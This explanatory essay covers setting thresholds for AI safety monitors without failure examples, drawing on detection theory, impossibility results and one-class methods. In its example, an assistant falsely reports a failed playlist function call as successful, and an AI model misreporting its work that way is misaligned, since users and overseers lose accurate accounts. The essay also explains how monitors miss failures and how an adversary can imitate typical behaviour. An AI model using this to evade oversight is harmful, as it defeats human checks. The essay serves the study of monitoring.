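# Setting thresholds for AI safety monitors without examples of the failures they must catch

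## What a threshold does, and what is missing when no failures are available

A safety monitor watches an AI model at work and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It scores the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and compares each score with a threshold. A score can apply to one message, a whole conversation, or a command that an AI agent is about to run. After an alarm, the operator may block the response, pass the conversation to a human reviewer, or only log it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, give the common reason for using monitors that fixing a model often looks much harder than watching it.

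Some monitors, called guard models, are classifiers trained on conversations labeled safe or unsafe, and their score is the estimated probability that an item is unsafe. Other monitors score how much an item differs from ordinary examples, whether or not the difference is harmful. In both cases, a higher score means a more suspicious item, and someone has to decide what score is too high.

Write P for the distribution of acceptable behaviour, Q for the distribution of unacceptable behaviour, s(x) for the score of an item x, and t for the threshold. The monitor flags x when s(x) > t. It can go wrong in two ways:

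- The **false-alarm rate** is the probability that s(x) > t when x comes from P.
- The **miss rate** is the probability that s(x) ≤ t when x comes from Q.

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is one minus the miss rate. Raising t reduces false alarms but lets more failures through, and lowering t does the reverse. Reducing both errors requires a better score. Mathematics cannot determine the right balance between them. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared this choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be required to convict a prisoner, where the answer depends on the punishment and on the danger that released criminals pose.

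The false-alarm rate is easy to set because doing so requires no examples of failures. If we score 10,000 acceptable conversations that played no part in training (a calibration set) and put t where 100 of the scores lie above it, the monitor will flag about 1% of acceptable traffic, provided the traffic resembles the calibration set. Setting the miss rate requires the same count over items from Q, and often there are none. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) point out in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* that earlier research on spotting unfamiliar categories had controlled only false alarms, although misses matter much more where safety is at stake.

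### A warning about "false positives"

Research papers disagree about which class to call "positive", so "false-positive rate" can mean either the rate of false alarms or the rate of misses. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) counts harmful prompts as positive, so its false-positive rate is the share of safe prompts that the monitor flags. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts familiar data as positive, so its false-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar items that get through.

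The clash matters most for a popular summary number, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, or FPR@95. Suppose acceptable scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and failures follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A threshold that passes 95% of acceptable items also passes 25% of failures, while one that catches 95% of failures flags 61% of acceptable items. Either 25% or 61% can be reported as the monitor's FPR@95, depending on whether acceptable items or failures count as positives.

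*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found that papers disagree about which class to call "positive", and that some don't state their choice. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) reports that studies even cite one another while switching between the two definitions without comment. The terms "false alarm" and "miss" avoid this ambiguity because their meaning doesn't depend on which class is called positive.

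### Why the failures are missing

Serious failures are often rare. Suppose the share of unacceptable items in traffic, written π, is one in 100,000. A team that reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations then has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. To collect a hundred failures, it would have to read about ten million conversations.

New kinds of failure also keep appearing. Developers train continually against known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, but Feng and colleagues note that a defence against one attack often does nothing against the next. Once developers have a good collection of examples of some failure, they use it to train the next model, which then mostly stops failing in that way. The failures that remain are therefore the kinds nobody had collected.

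Developers usually have some examples of failures, and may have thousands of labelled toxic replies or dangerous instructions. But they lack a sample of the failures that will turn up next, which are the ones whose miss rate they want to know.

Language models that act as assistants can call functions, small programs that send an email or add an item to a to-do list. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a monitor whose training data contains only successful function calls, in conversations that are all labeled "safe". After deployment, a call fails. In one of their test conversations, a user asks for a gym playlist called "Gym Beats" with three songs. The assistant calls the playlist function, which returns an error, and then tells the user that the playlist is ready.

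Every function call in that guard model's training data was labeled "safe", so the model can easily pass this one too, even though a person reading the log would catch the lie in seconds. The training data contain no failed calls, so they provide no information about what score a lie about one will get or where t must be set to catch it.

### The best test needs both distributions

Statisticians worked out long ago what the ideal monitor looks like when both P and Q are known. Neyman and Pearson began by noting that the false-alarm rate can be made as low as desired by flagging a small enough region of possible observations. But many regions share the same false-alarm rate, and they can differ enormously in what they catch. Neyman and Pearson drew four such regions on a plane, with two possible alternatives to the hypothesis under test. The region that worked best against one alternative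 was not the best against the other.

Their result, now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma, picks out the winner. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probability densities of P and Q, and fix a false-alarm limit a. Among all rules that keep within the limit, the lowest miss rate belongs to the rule

flag x when q(x)/p(x) > c,

with the constant c set so that the rule flags a share a of acceptable items. In words, flag the items that are most over-represented among failures relative to acceptable behaviour.

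To prove this, let A be the region the rule flags, and let B be any other region with the same false-alarm rate. Outside their overlap, the rest of A and the rest of B have the same probability m under P. Inside A, the density q is more than c times p, so the rest of A contains at least a fraction c·m of the failures. Outside A, q is at most c times p, so the rest of B contains at most a fraction c·m. Hence A catches at least as many failures as B.

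The ratio q(x)/p(x) cannot be computed without q, and a developer with only acceptable examples can at best estimate the denominator. The usual substitute is to flag items where p(x) is low, that is, items that are rare among acceptable ones. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) explains that this is the best test if q is constant wherever acceptable items occur, meaning that failures are spread evenly over that whole region. If failures instead cluster where acceptable behaviour is common, the substitute can do arbitrarily badly. A monitor built from acceptable data alone therefore still depends on a guess about Q, which is easy to overlook because it is implicit in the choice of score.

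### One calibration set, three miss rates

Suppose the scores of acceptable items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold t = 2.33 then gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose the scores of failures also follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but its mean can vary.

| Scores of failures | Miss rate at t = 2.33 | Threshold needed for a 5% miss rate | False-alarm rate at that threshold |
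|---|---|---|---|
| N(3,1) | 25% | 1.36 | 9% |
| N(1,1) | 91% | −0.64 | 74% |
| N(0,1) | 99% | −1.64 | 95% |

The calibration data come from N(0,1) in all three rows, regardless of how the failures are distributed. A procedure that uses only those data must therefore return the same threshold, and the same estimate of the miss rate, whether the monitor catches three quarters of the failures or one in a hundred. More calibration data would not help, because the example already assumes that P is known exactly. Impossibility proofs extend this point well beyond normal distributions.

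The test in the first two rows is optimal, so a badly chosen test doesn't explain the misses. When failures follow N(m,1), the ratio q/p equals exp(m·s − m²/2), which rises with s for every positive m. Flagging high scores is therefore the best possible rule whether m is 3 or 1. Neyman and Pearson used essentially this case to show that one rejection region can be best against a whole family of alternatives. A developer who knew only that failures push the score upward could build the optimal monitor without knowing whether it misses 25% of them or 91%. In the last row the ratio is 1 everywhere, so no rule based on this score can beat flagging items at random.

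If failures lower the score, the threshold misses even more of them. For example, if their scores follow N(−1,1), a threshold of 2.33 misses 99.96% of failures. The best rule would then flag the lowest scores, which look the most reassuring.

Real detectors behave in much the same way. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two methods for spotting unfamiliar images, ODIN and SNGP, both trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. In one comparison, they set each method's threshold to pass 95% of CIFAR-10 images, a 5% false-alarm rate. ODIN then missed 4.3% of the unfamiliar images from a reduced version of ImageNet, 11.4% from LSUN and 50.9% from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. SNGP missed 14.1%, 5.0% and 5.0%. SVHN was the hardest collection for ODIN but tied for easiest for SNGP, and testing on CIFAR-10 images alone would not have shown this,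 however many were used.

### Three things to find out

It helps to keep apart three questions that discussions of monitoring tend to run together.

A calibration set gives an estimate of P, the distribution of acceptable traffic, but it describes only the traffic it came from. Ganguly and colleagues used about 40,000 items from three public collections of instructions and conversations to represent acceptable use. Those items may represent the collections well but a bank's customer messages poorly. More data from the same collections would reduce sampling error but not the mismatch with real traffic. Both problems affect the false-alarm rate, and solving them would still leave the miss rate unknown. *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2006) assumes that P is completely known and that the classifier faces an adversary.

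Ganguly and colleagues argue that, for attacks, unusual very nearly means unacceptable, since a hostile prompt must depart from natural language to exploit a model's weak points. That is plausible for prompts full of scrambled text but much less convincing for the playlist. A cheerful message saying that the playlist is ready is about as typical as an assistant's messages get. The error is what makes that conversation unusual, and the conversation would have been equally unfamiliar if the assistant had reported the error honestly. Novelty therefore gives a monitor no basis for flagging the lie over the truth. Feng and colleagues accept that such monitors will flag harmless oddities, and suggest that developers add those to the training data as they find them.

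A detector can also make the opposite mistake and score something new as ordinary. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Because the classifier had never needed features that separate dogs from cats, the two overlapped heavily in its internal representation. A standard distance score ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That is very close to the bottom row of the table above. People easily tell dogs from cats, so the pictures contained the information needed to separate them, but the score did not reflect it.

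Sometimes nothing is known about Q, but even fairly modest knowledge can help a lot. In the bell-curve example, an assurance that failures raise the mean score by at least 3, with the same spread, would cap the miss rate at about 25% without any observed failures. That cap is only as trustworthy as the assurance. Knowledge about Q can also come from deployment. Liu and colleagues combine clean examples with unlabelled traffic that contains some failures, and obtain a guarantee on the detection rate. The guarantee requires an upper limit on π, and future failures must come from the same distribution as those already in the traffic.

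## Why acceptable examples alone cannot bound the miss rate

In the bell-curve table, one calibration set was consistent with three very different miss rates. Every method that uses only a sample from P, without unlabelled traffic or an assumption about Q, has the same problem, because its estimate of the miss rate has the same distribution whichever failures occur in deployment.

This lets us calculate how wrong an estimate can be. Suppose two candidate Qs have miss rates m₁ and m₂ at the chosen threshold, a distance D apart, and let M be the estimate. For any value of M, its distances from m₁ and m₂ add up to at least D. This also holds on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn, because M has the same distribution under both Qs. So for at least one of the two Qs, the average error is at least D/2, whatever the sample size. The first and last rows of the table have miss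 rates of 25% and 99%, so D is 74 percentage points, and every method is off by at least 37 points on average for one of them. Always guessing 62% meets this limit, since it is off by 37 points for both.

Operators often want a bound, such as "with 95% confidence, the monitor's miss rate is at most U", but a bound is no easier to obtain than an estimate. A valid bound must hold for every Q, including one whose items all score below the threshold, for which the miss rate is 100%. For that Q, U must equal 100% in at least 95% of samples. But U is computed from acceptable examples alone, so its distribution is the same for every Q. U will therefore equal 100% at least 95% of the time, however good the monitor is.

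The same reasoning applies to related problems. *Learning to Test* (2026) considers a system observed under baseline conditions and then deployed under conditions the baseline only partly covers. It constructs two systems that behave identically throughout the baseline, but only one still meets the requirement in deployment. Any test based on the available data rejects both equally often, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the real problem at most 5% of the time. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a similar pair of worlds to prove that every detector calibrated without labels needs some assumption that separates the two. It credits this classical technique to the statistician Huber in 1965 and to Blanchard and colleagues.

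### Every score has a blind spot

So far, the problem has been that nobody can tell how good the monitor is, even if it is excellent. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove a limit on the monitor itself. For almost any score used to detect out-of-distribution items (those that do not come from P), there is a distribution Q, different from P, for which the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The result holds even if the designer knows P exactly, so a poor estimate of P cannot be the cause.

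The proof relies on the fact that a score reduces an item, perhaps a whole conversation, to one number, so many different items usually share each score. If we change which items occur at each score but keep the distribution of scores the same, the monitor flags the new distribution of items exactly as often as the old one.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane. Let P be the standard two-dimensional bell curve, centred on the origin, and let the score be the density of P, which depends only on a point's distance from the centre. Suppose we draw points from P and reflect any that fall in the upper-left or lower-right quadrant across the horizontal axis. Those two quadrants are now empty, but every point keeps its distance from the centre and therefore its score. A monitor that judges points one at a time by their density cannot detect the change, although a person would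 notice it on a plot of a few dozen points.

Something similar could happen with text. Suppose an assistant has a thousand acceptable replies, all equally probable, and a fault makes it send the same ten of them over and over, whatever the user asks. A monitor that scores each reply by its probability would give the same scores as before the fault. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the proof to show that several different Qs can have the same score distribution as P, so the score cannot distinguish those Qs from one another either.

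A better model of P can even make detection slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues used the output of GLOW, an image generator trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, as the acceptable distribution, so that they knew the density of P exactly. They then trained a second, less accurate GLOW on 40,000 images from the first. With photographs of celebrities as the unfamiliar items, the exact density ranked a random familiar and a random unfamiliar image correctly 96% of the time, while the second model did so 98% of the time because its errors happened to be larger on faces. The difference is small and comes from one pair of image collections, but it is evidence against the idea that a good enough description of acceptable behaviour will eventually be enough to catch the failures.

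### A game against whoever picks the failures

Zhang and colleagues fix a score and then look for a Q on which it performs badly. The next step is to let the designer prepare for this and ask what the best possible rule can guarantee. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010) treat this as a game between a learner and an adversary in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, which extends their earlier paper.

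There are N possible items, and item i has probability pᵢ > 0 under P. The learner knows P exactly. It chooses the probability r(i) of flagging each item i, subject to the false-alarm rate, the sum of pᵢr(i), not exceeding the limit a. The adversary sees all of this and then chooses Q, with probabilities qᵢ. The learner wants to maximise the detection rate, the sum of qᵢr(i), and the adversary wants to minimise it. A *fixed* rule sets every r(i) to 0 or 1, so the same item always gets the same verdict. Any ordinary monitor with a threshold uses a fixed rule. A *randomised* rule may also use values in between.

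If the adversary can choose any Q at all, the solution takes only a few steps:

1. Let r_min be the smallest of the flagging probabilities. The detection rate is an average of the r(i), so it can never be lower than r_min.
2. The adversary can push it down to exactly r_min by putting all of Q on an item with that flagging probability.
3. The false-alarm rate is also an average of the r(i), so r_min cannot be higher than a.
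4. Under a fixed rule, r_min is either 0 or 1. Since it cannot exceed a, which is below 1, it must be 0. The adversary picks an item that the monitor always accepts, and the miss rate is 100%.
5. Under a randomised rule, the highest possible r_min is a. The learner reaches it only by setting r(i) = a for every item, and the miss rate is then 1 − a whatever the adversary does.

The optimal monitor in step 5 ignores its input. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, it flags a random 1% of all inputs and guarantees a miss rate of 99%.

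El-Yaniv and Nisenson compare the false-alarm limit to a budget. Flagging item i uses pᵢ of the budget and catches qᵢ of the failures. A learner who knew the failure distribution Q would flag the items with the highest qᵢ/pᵢ first, which is the Neyman-Pearson rule. Here the adversary chooses Q after the learner has decided what to flag, so the only safe choice is to flag every item with the same probability.

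The coin is the only optimal solution to the game, but that doesn't make it a good design for a monitor. Suppose that an assistant's behaviour falls into four kinds, making up 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1% of acceptable traffic, and that the false-alarm limit is 1%. A fixed monitor that flags the two rarest kinds uses up the whole limit and misses every failure of the most common kind. The coin flags everything with a probability of 1%, so it catches 1% of failures of any kind. A third monitor could always flag the rarest kind and flag everything else with a probability of 0.9%. Hardly anyone would prefer the coin to this monitor, which lowers guaranteed detection from 1% to 0.9% but catches every failure of the rarest kind.

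El-Yaniv and Nisenson observe that limiting what the adversary knows about the monitor does not lower the best achievable miss rate. An adversary who knows nothing about the monitor can still choose Q = P, and the detection rate then equals the false-alarm rate, which cannot exceed a.

Q = P is possible even though acceptable and unacceptable behaviour differ, because a monitor sees only part of the situation. If it reads only the assistant's last message, a false announcement that the "Gym Beats" playlist is ready can match a true one word for word. A monitor that reads the whole log, including the error, can at least in principle tell them apart. The impossibility might therefore come from overlap between P and Q, in which case giving the monitor enough information would remove it. Learning theorists have examined that possibility in some detail.

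### What it would mean to learn detection

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar items from familiar ones alone. In the simplest version, they judge a monitor by its overall error,

(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × miss rate.

The algorithm receives n examples from P and picks a rule from some class, such as all the rules a certain neural network can represent. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm picks rules whose overall error is, on average, within ε(n) of the lowest in the class, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) has to work for every combination of P, Q and π under consideration.

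They derive a condition that any learnable problem must meet. For every value of π, the lowest overall error in the class must equal (1 − π) times the lowest false-alarm rate plus π times the lowest miss rate. Different rules may achieve those two minimums. Most classes contain a rule that flags nothing, which has no false alarms, and a rule that flags everything, which has no misses. Both minimums are then zero, so the lowest overall error must also be zero. This requires the class to contain rules that come arbitrarily close to making no errors of either kind, and no such rules exist if P and Q overlap.

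The condition is necessary because the training data carry no information about π, the share of traffic that is unacceptable. Suppose acceptable scores follow N(0,1) and failures follow N(3,1). The threshold with the lowest overall error is 1.5 if half the traffic is unacceptable, about 3.0 if 1% is, and about 3.8 if 0.1% is. The training data are the same in all three cases, so a threshold set from them can't be close to the best one in each.

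An operator who has fixed a false-alarm limit is not minimizing overall error and does not need π to set t. However, Fang and colleagues prove a parallel result for AUC, which does not depend on π. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random failure as more suspicious than a random acceptable item. Detection is learnable in this sense only if a single score is close to the best against every Q under consideration. When P is N(0,1), no single score can be close to the best against both N(1,1) and N(−1,1), because the best score for the first ranks larger values as more suspicious and the best score for the second ranks them as less suspicious.

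Detection can remain unlearnable even when P and Q never produce the same item. Fang and colleagues prove this for classes of rules with a finite *VC dimension*, which measures a class's flexibility as the largest number of items that its rules can divide into flagged and accepted in every possible way. A finite VC dimension ensures that an algorithm can learn when it has examples of both acceptable items and failures.

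For fully connected neural networks, they find that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts of limited length form a finite set, but the result has no practical use for a language-model monitor. The guarantee takes effect once the sample has covered the acceptable texts, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of a thousand pieces.

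### Failures hidden in a gap

Fang and colleagues' impossibility result for the case without overlap depends on the rules having limited flexibility. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, remove that limit. They show that detection can still be unlearnable, even when the learner can keep drawing acceptable examples with no sample size fixed in advance.

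The proof uses numbers between 0 and 1 in place of conversations. In one world, acceptable items are spread evenly over the interval. In another, acceptable items never fall in a gap of width ε, and the probability removed from the gap goes to a point far away. Every failure in this second world sits on a single point y inside the gap, so P and Q don't overlap. But M examples from the first world will all fall outside that stretch of the interval with probability at least 1 − Mε, and ε can be as small as needed. The learner will then almost always see data that fit both worlds equally well, and must treat y the same way in both.

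Suppose the learner's overall error is at most λ in every world. Accepting y adds π to the error in the gapped world, so the learner can accept y with probability at most λ/π. The gap could be anywhere in the interval, so this limit applies to every point. In the even world, the learner must therefore flag, on average, at least a share 1 − λ/π of acceptable items. This adds at least (1 − π)(1 − λ/π) to the error there, so (1 − π)(1 − λ/π) ≤ λ, which rearranges to λ ≥ π(1 − π).

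This leaves only a weak guarantee. If failures make up 1% of traffic, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an overall error of 1%. The bound is 0.99%, so no method that learns only from acceptable examples can be guaranteed to reduce the error by more than a hundredth compared with having no monitor.

The construction also gives a lower bound on the miss rate of a monitor with a false-alarm limit. A learner that flags at most a fraction a of the even world accepts at least 1 − a of the interval on average, so it accepts some point y with probability at least 1 − a. If the failures are at y, the expected miss rate is at least 1 − a, minus an amount that vanishes as the gap narrows. This matches the coin's guarantee, even though acceptable and unacceptable items do not overlap here.

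A payment system roughly illustrates this gap. Suppose an assistant may send money to any of ten million accounts except one that belongs to a fraudster. Ten thousand acceptable payments identify at most ten thousand harmless accounts and give no information about which of the others is the fraudster's. A short list of accounts reported for fraud might identify it immediately, but such a list is information about Q.

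Garov and Chaudhuri's example also refutes a 2022 conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The conjecture was that detection is learnable whenever the class of rules is learnable in the ordinary way and contains, for each P and Q, a rule that is nearly the best on both kinds of error. The class of rules that accept everything between 0 and 1 except a single point meets both requirements, but detection is not learnable for it. Its VC dimension is 1, so excessive complexity can't be the cause. Detection does become learnable under further assumptions, for instance if there is a known minimum distance between failures and acceptable items.

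Examples of failures can also affect whether detection is possible. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a detector that must eventually decide whether a model produces false statements. If the detector sees only correct statements, its task is as hard as identifying an unknown language from example sentences alone, a problem with a long record of negative results. Detection is always possible if it also sees incorrect statements labelled as such. But the proof assumes that the labelled list eventually includes every possible statement, far more than any developer will collect.

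### If detection is impossible, why do detectors work?

This may not match the experience of people who build detectors, because their detectors often work. With a 1% false-alarm limit, the best combination of monitors that Feng and colleagues tested caught 44.8% of alignment failures on average, while flagging 1% of outputs at random would catch 1%.

These findings are consistent because the theorems show that no method works for every Q, while Feng and colleagues measured performance on particular Qs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest two reasons why detectors perform so much better in practice than the theory implies. Real data and benchmarks may have convenient properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar items. The theory also assumes an opponent who picks the worst possible P and Q for each algorithm, and nobody chooses benchmarks that way. They would like a theory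 of average performance instead, and concede that their own positive results do not yet explain why practical detectors succeed in so many applications.

A theory of average performance might well be more informative, but it would still need assumptions about Q, because an average requires a list of possible Qs and a weight for each. Whoever builds a benchmark chooses these by deciding which failures to include. The 44.8% is good evidence about failures like those in the test. The D/2 argument still applies to a kind of failure unlike any of them, because the benchmark results would have been the same whatever that failure looked like.

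The theorems also don't show that bad Qs are common. Nobody expects real failures to sit on a single point in an invisible gap. Some well-known detector failures probably have a more ordinary cause. Image models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, so a monitor that flags improbable images does worse than chance on them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models. They argue that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, so a correct model would give these photographs zero probability and the monitor would catch them all. They admit that this assumption is untestable. If they are right, the impossibility theorems have little to do with these failures, and better models could fix them.

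Still, a bad Q can occur without an adversary. Li and colleagues' classifier produced a score that barely beat chance on dogs that no adversary had chosen. The worst case matters much more when there is an adversary. Someone writing jailbreaks can try prompts until one gets through, and El-Yaniv and Nisenson point out that an intruder who has watched legitimate users will imitate their most common behaviour, which a monitor that looks for rare events is least likely to flag.

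Ordinary maintenance can also shift failures toward the kinds a monitor misses. Suppose a model produces 500 failures of kind A, of which the monitor catches 95%, and 500 of kind B, of which it catches 10%. The overall miss rate is 47.5%. The developers study the alarms, which are mostly of kind A, and retrain the model until kind A disappears. The model now fails half as often, but every remaining failure is of kind B, so the monitor's miss rate has risen to 90% even though its score, threshold and false-alarm rate haven't changed.

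## Choosing a score that ranks behaviour by how unusual it is

A developer who has only acceptable examples usually uses a score that rises as an item becomes less like those examples. Methods that learn a score from only one kind of data are called one-class learning. They work on numbers, so the developer first has to describe each item by a list of measurements, x, which can be simple counts or the internal activity of a neural network.

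For example, a monitor could measure the length of a user's request and the length of the assistant's reply, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Long requests tend to get long replies, so we assume a correlation of 0.8. We also assume that acceptable conversations follow a two-dimensional bell curve. On a plot, they form a cloud stretched along the diagonal.

### Drawing a boundary around acceptable behaviour

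Infinitely many regions of the plane hold 99% of this cloud, and a monitor could accept any one of them and keep to a false-alarm limit of 1%. One-class methods mostly aim for the smallest. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, define the minimum-volume set as the solution of

minimise μ(G) over all regions G with P(G) ≥ 1 − a,

where μ(G) is the volume of G, or its area in a plane. A closely related idea is the density level set, {x : p(x) > γ}, which contains every point where acceptable items are denser than some level γ. Every density level set is also the minimum-volume set for the share of items it holds, so both ideas lead to the score s(x) = −log p(x). They differ in what the developer has to choose. Few people have any feeling for the right value of a density, whereas 1 − a is just the share of acceptable items to let through.

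The simplest estimate that Scott and Nowak try is a histogram. It divides the plane into square cells, counts the examples in each, and accepts cells, fullest first, until they hold the required share of the examples. This works well for two measurements, which need only 100 cells if each measurement is divided into ten, but a hundred measurements would need 10¹⁰⁰ cells.

They also prove a guarantee for picking the smallest region from a limited family, such as all ellipses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen region is no larger than the best in the family, and its false-alarm rate exceeds a by at most 2φ, where

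φ = √(32(V ln n + ln(8/δ))/n),

n is the number of examples and V is the family's VC dimension. Ellipses in a plane have V = 5. For 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, 2φ comes to 81 percentage points, which is useless, and even ten million examples only bring it down to about 3. A developer does better to fit the region first and set the threshold afterwards on a calibration set.

For a bell curve the minimum-volume set is an ellipse, and the squared Mahalanobis distance gives it directly:

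d²(x) = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m).

Here m is the mean of the acceptable items and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. In the example, d² = (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²)/0.36, and flagging everything with d² > 9.2 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. When acceptable items fall into several classes, the usual score is the distance to the nearest class mean. Li and colleagues applied this version to a classifier's internal features in the test where dogs looked like cats.

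Reconstruction error takes a different route. The developer trains an encoder E to squeeze acceptable items into fewer numbers and a decoder D to rebuild them, then scores a new item by how badly the rebuilding goes:

s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖².

Suppose the encoder in the example keeps one number, the position along the diagonal. The error is then the squared distance from the diagonal, (x₁ − x₂)²/2, and a threshold of 1.3 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

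| Conversation (request, reply) | Distance from centre | Squared Mahalanobis distance (flag above 9.2) | Reconstruction error (flag above 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long request, long reply (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Long request, curt reply (2, −2) | 2.8 | 40 | 8 |
| Enormous request, enormous reply (6, 6) | 8.5 | 40 | 0 |

The first two conversations lie equally far from the centre, but only the second breaks the usual pattern, and both scores flag it. The third is just as unusual as the second by Mahalanobis distance, but its reconstruction error is zero because it lies exactly on the diagonal. Even with the same data and false-alarm rate, the choice of score determines which kind of unusual conversation the monitor misses.

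### The one-class support vector machine

Real clouds of data can be curved or broken into pieces, and an ellipse fits them badly. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, proposed a method that can follow such shapes without estimating the density. It starts from a measure of similarity between two items, often k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2h²), which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The score compares a new item with the training examples x₁, …, xₙ:

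s(x) = b − Σᵢ wᵢ k(xᵢ, x).

The monitor flags x when s(x) > 0, that is, when x's weighted similarity to the examples is less than b. Geometrically, the similarity measure places every item in a high-dimensional space, and training finds the flat boundary that best separates the examples from the origin.

A parameter ν between 0 and 1 limits the fraction of the n training examples that the finished monitor can flag. Training gives each example a non-negative weight wᵢ of at most 1/(νn), and the weights must add up to 1. Every flagged example has the maximum weight, so there can be at most νn of them. At least νn examples must have a positive weight, because the weights of fewer examples could not add up to 1. These examples, called support vectors, are the only ones the monitor has to store. With 10,000 examples and ν = 0.01, the monitor flags at most 100 of its training examples and stores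 at least 100.

So ν limits false alarms on the training data, and under mild conditions the share flagged approaches ν as the data grow. It doesn't limit the miss rate. El-Yaniv and Nisenson note in their survey of earlier work that the accepted region isn't even guaranteed to be close to the smallest possible. They report that an ordinary two-class support vector machine, trained to separate the examples from uniformly scattered artificial points, found much smaller regions at about the same false-alarm rate.

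### The failures these scores assume

If failures are spread evenly, the miss rate is proportional to the volume of the accepted region, so minimising the volume also minimises the miss rate. Suppose that failures in the two-measurement example are spread evenly over the square from −10 to 10 on each axis, which has an area of 400. The Mahalanobis ellipse has an area of 17.4, so it misses the 4.3% of failures that fall inside it. A circle that also holds 99% of acceptable items needs an area of about 38, and misses 9.5%.

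Scott and Nowak state that the minimum-volume set is the acceptance region of the Neyman-Pearson test of P against μ. Using it therefore means treating μ, the measure of volume, as the distribution of failures. They count it as an advantage that the set stays the same however large a square μ covers, but the miss rate changes with the size of the square. If the failures spread over a square twice as wide, the same ellipse misses only 1.1% of them. If they follow the same bell curve as acceptable conversations, it misses 99%.

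Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, make the hidden second distribution, μ, explicit. They mix acceptable items with draws from μ in the proportion 1 to γ, where γ is a fixed level. If h(x) is the density of acceptable items relative to μ, then by Bayes' rule an item x from this mixture is more likely to have come from the acceptable items than from μ exactly when h(x) > γ. The density level set, where h(x) > γ, is therefore the best classifier for telling the two sources apart, and a developer can build it by training an ordinary classifier on samples from both.

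This also gives a way to compare detectors on test data, which is otherwise hard when nobody has a failure to test on. But the comparison only shows which detector does best on draws from μ. Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods, including nearest-neighbour density estimates and mixtures of bell curves, rely on the unstated assumption that μ is uniform. *Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) calls the conditions under which the standard approach is optimal extremely unlikely.

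### "Uniform" depends on the units

Suppose acceptable replies have a median length of 100 words, and the natural logarithm of the length follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. One developer measures length in words and finds that the shortest interval holding 95% of acceptable replies runs from about 3 words to 519. Another measures length on a logarithmic scale, where the shortest such interval runs from about 14 words to 710. A ten-word reply sets off only the second developer's monitor, and a 600-word reply sets off only the first's. Both developers know P exactly, and both monitors have a false-alarm rate of 5%.

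They disagree because "evenly spread" means something different on each scale. An even spread over word counts puts ten times as many failures between 100 and 1,000 words as between 10 and 100, while an even spread on the logarithmic scale puts equal numbers in both ranges.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how far this can go. If z = f(x) is a reversible change of scale, the density of z is

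p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x)/|f′(x)|,

so stretching a stretch of the axis lowers the density there and squeezing it raises the density. Replace each reply's length by its rank among acceptable replies, for example, and the density is the same everywhere, so a monitor that looks for low density has nothing to go on. Other scales produce any ranking one likes. For a positive continuous function g that stays above some positive minimum, define z by dz/dx = p(x)/g(x). The density of z is then p(x) divided by p(x)/g(x), which is g(x). A perfect density model can therefore rank items in any order at all, depending on how someone chose to write them down.

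Their picture of 15,625 coloured pixels illustrates this. Almost all the pixels are near-black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. By density, white is no more unusual than black, because the near-black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much of the colour scale, which leaves each near-black shade about as rare as white. The monitor therefore flags only the dark grey, although most people would pick out the white pixels as odd.

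Le Lan and Dinh see a similar freedom with text, where a developer can choose which replies to count as the same, even though there is no continuous scale to stretch. If an assistant answers "Done." and "Done!" equally often, treating them as one reply gives it twice the probability of either alone.

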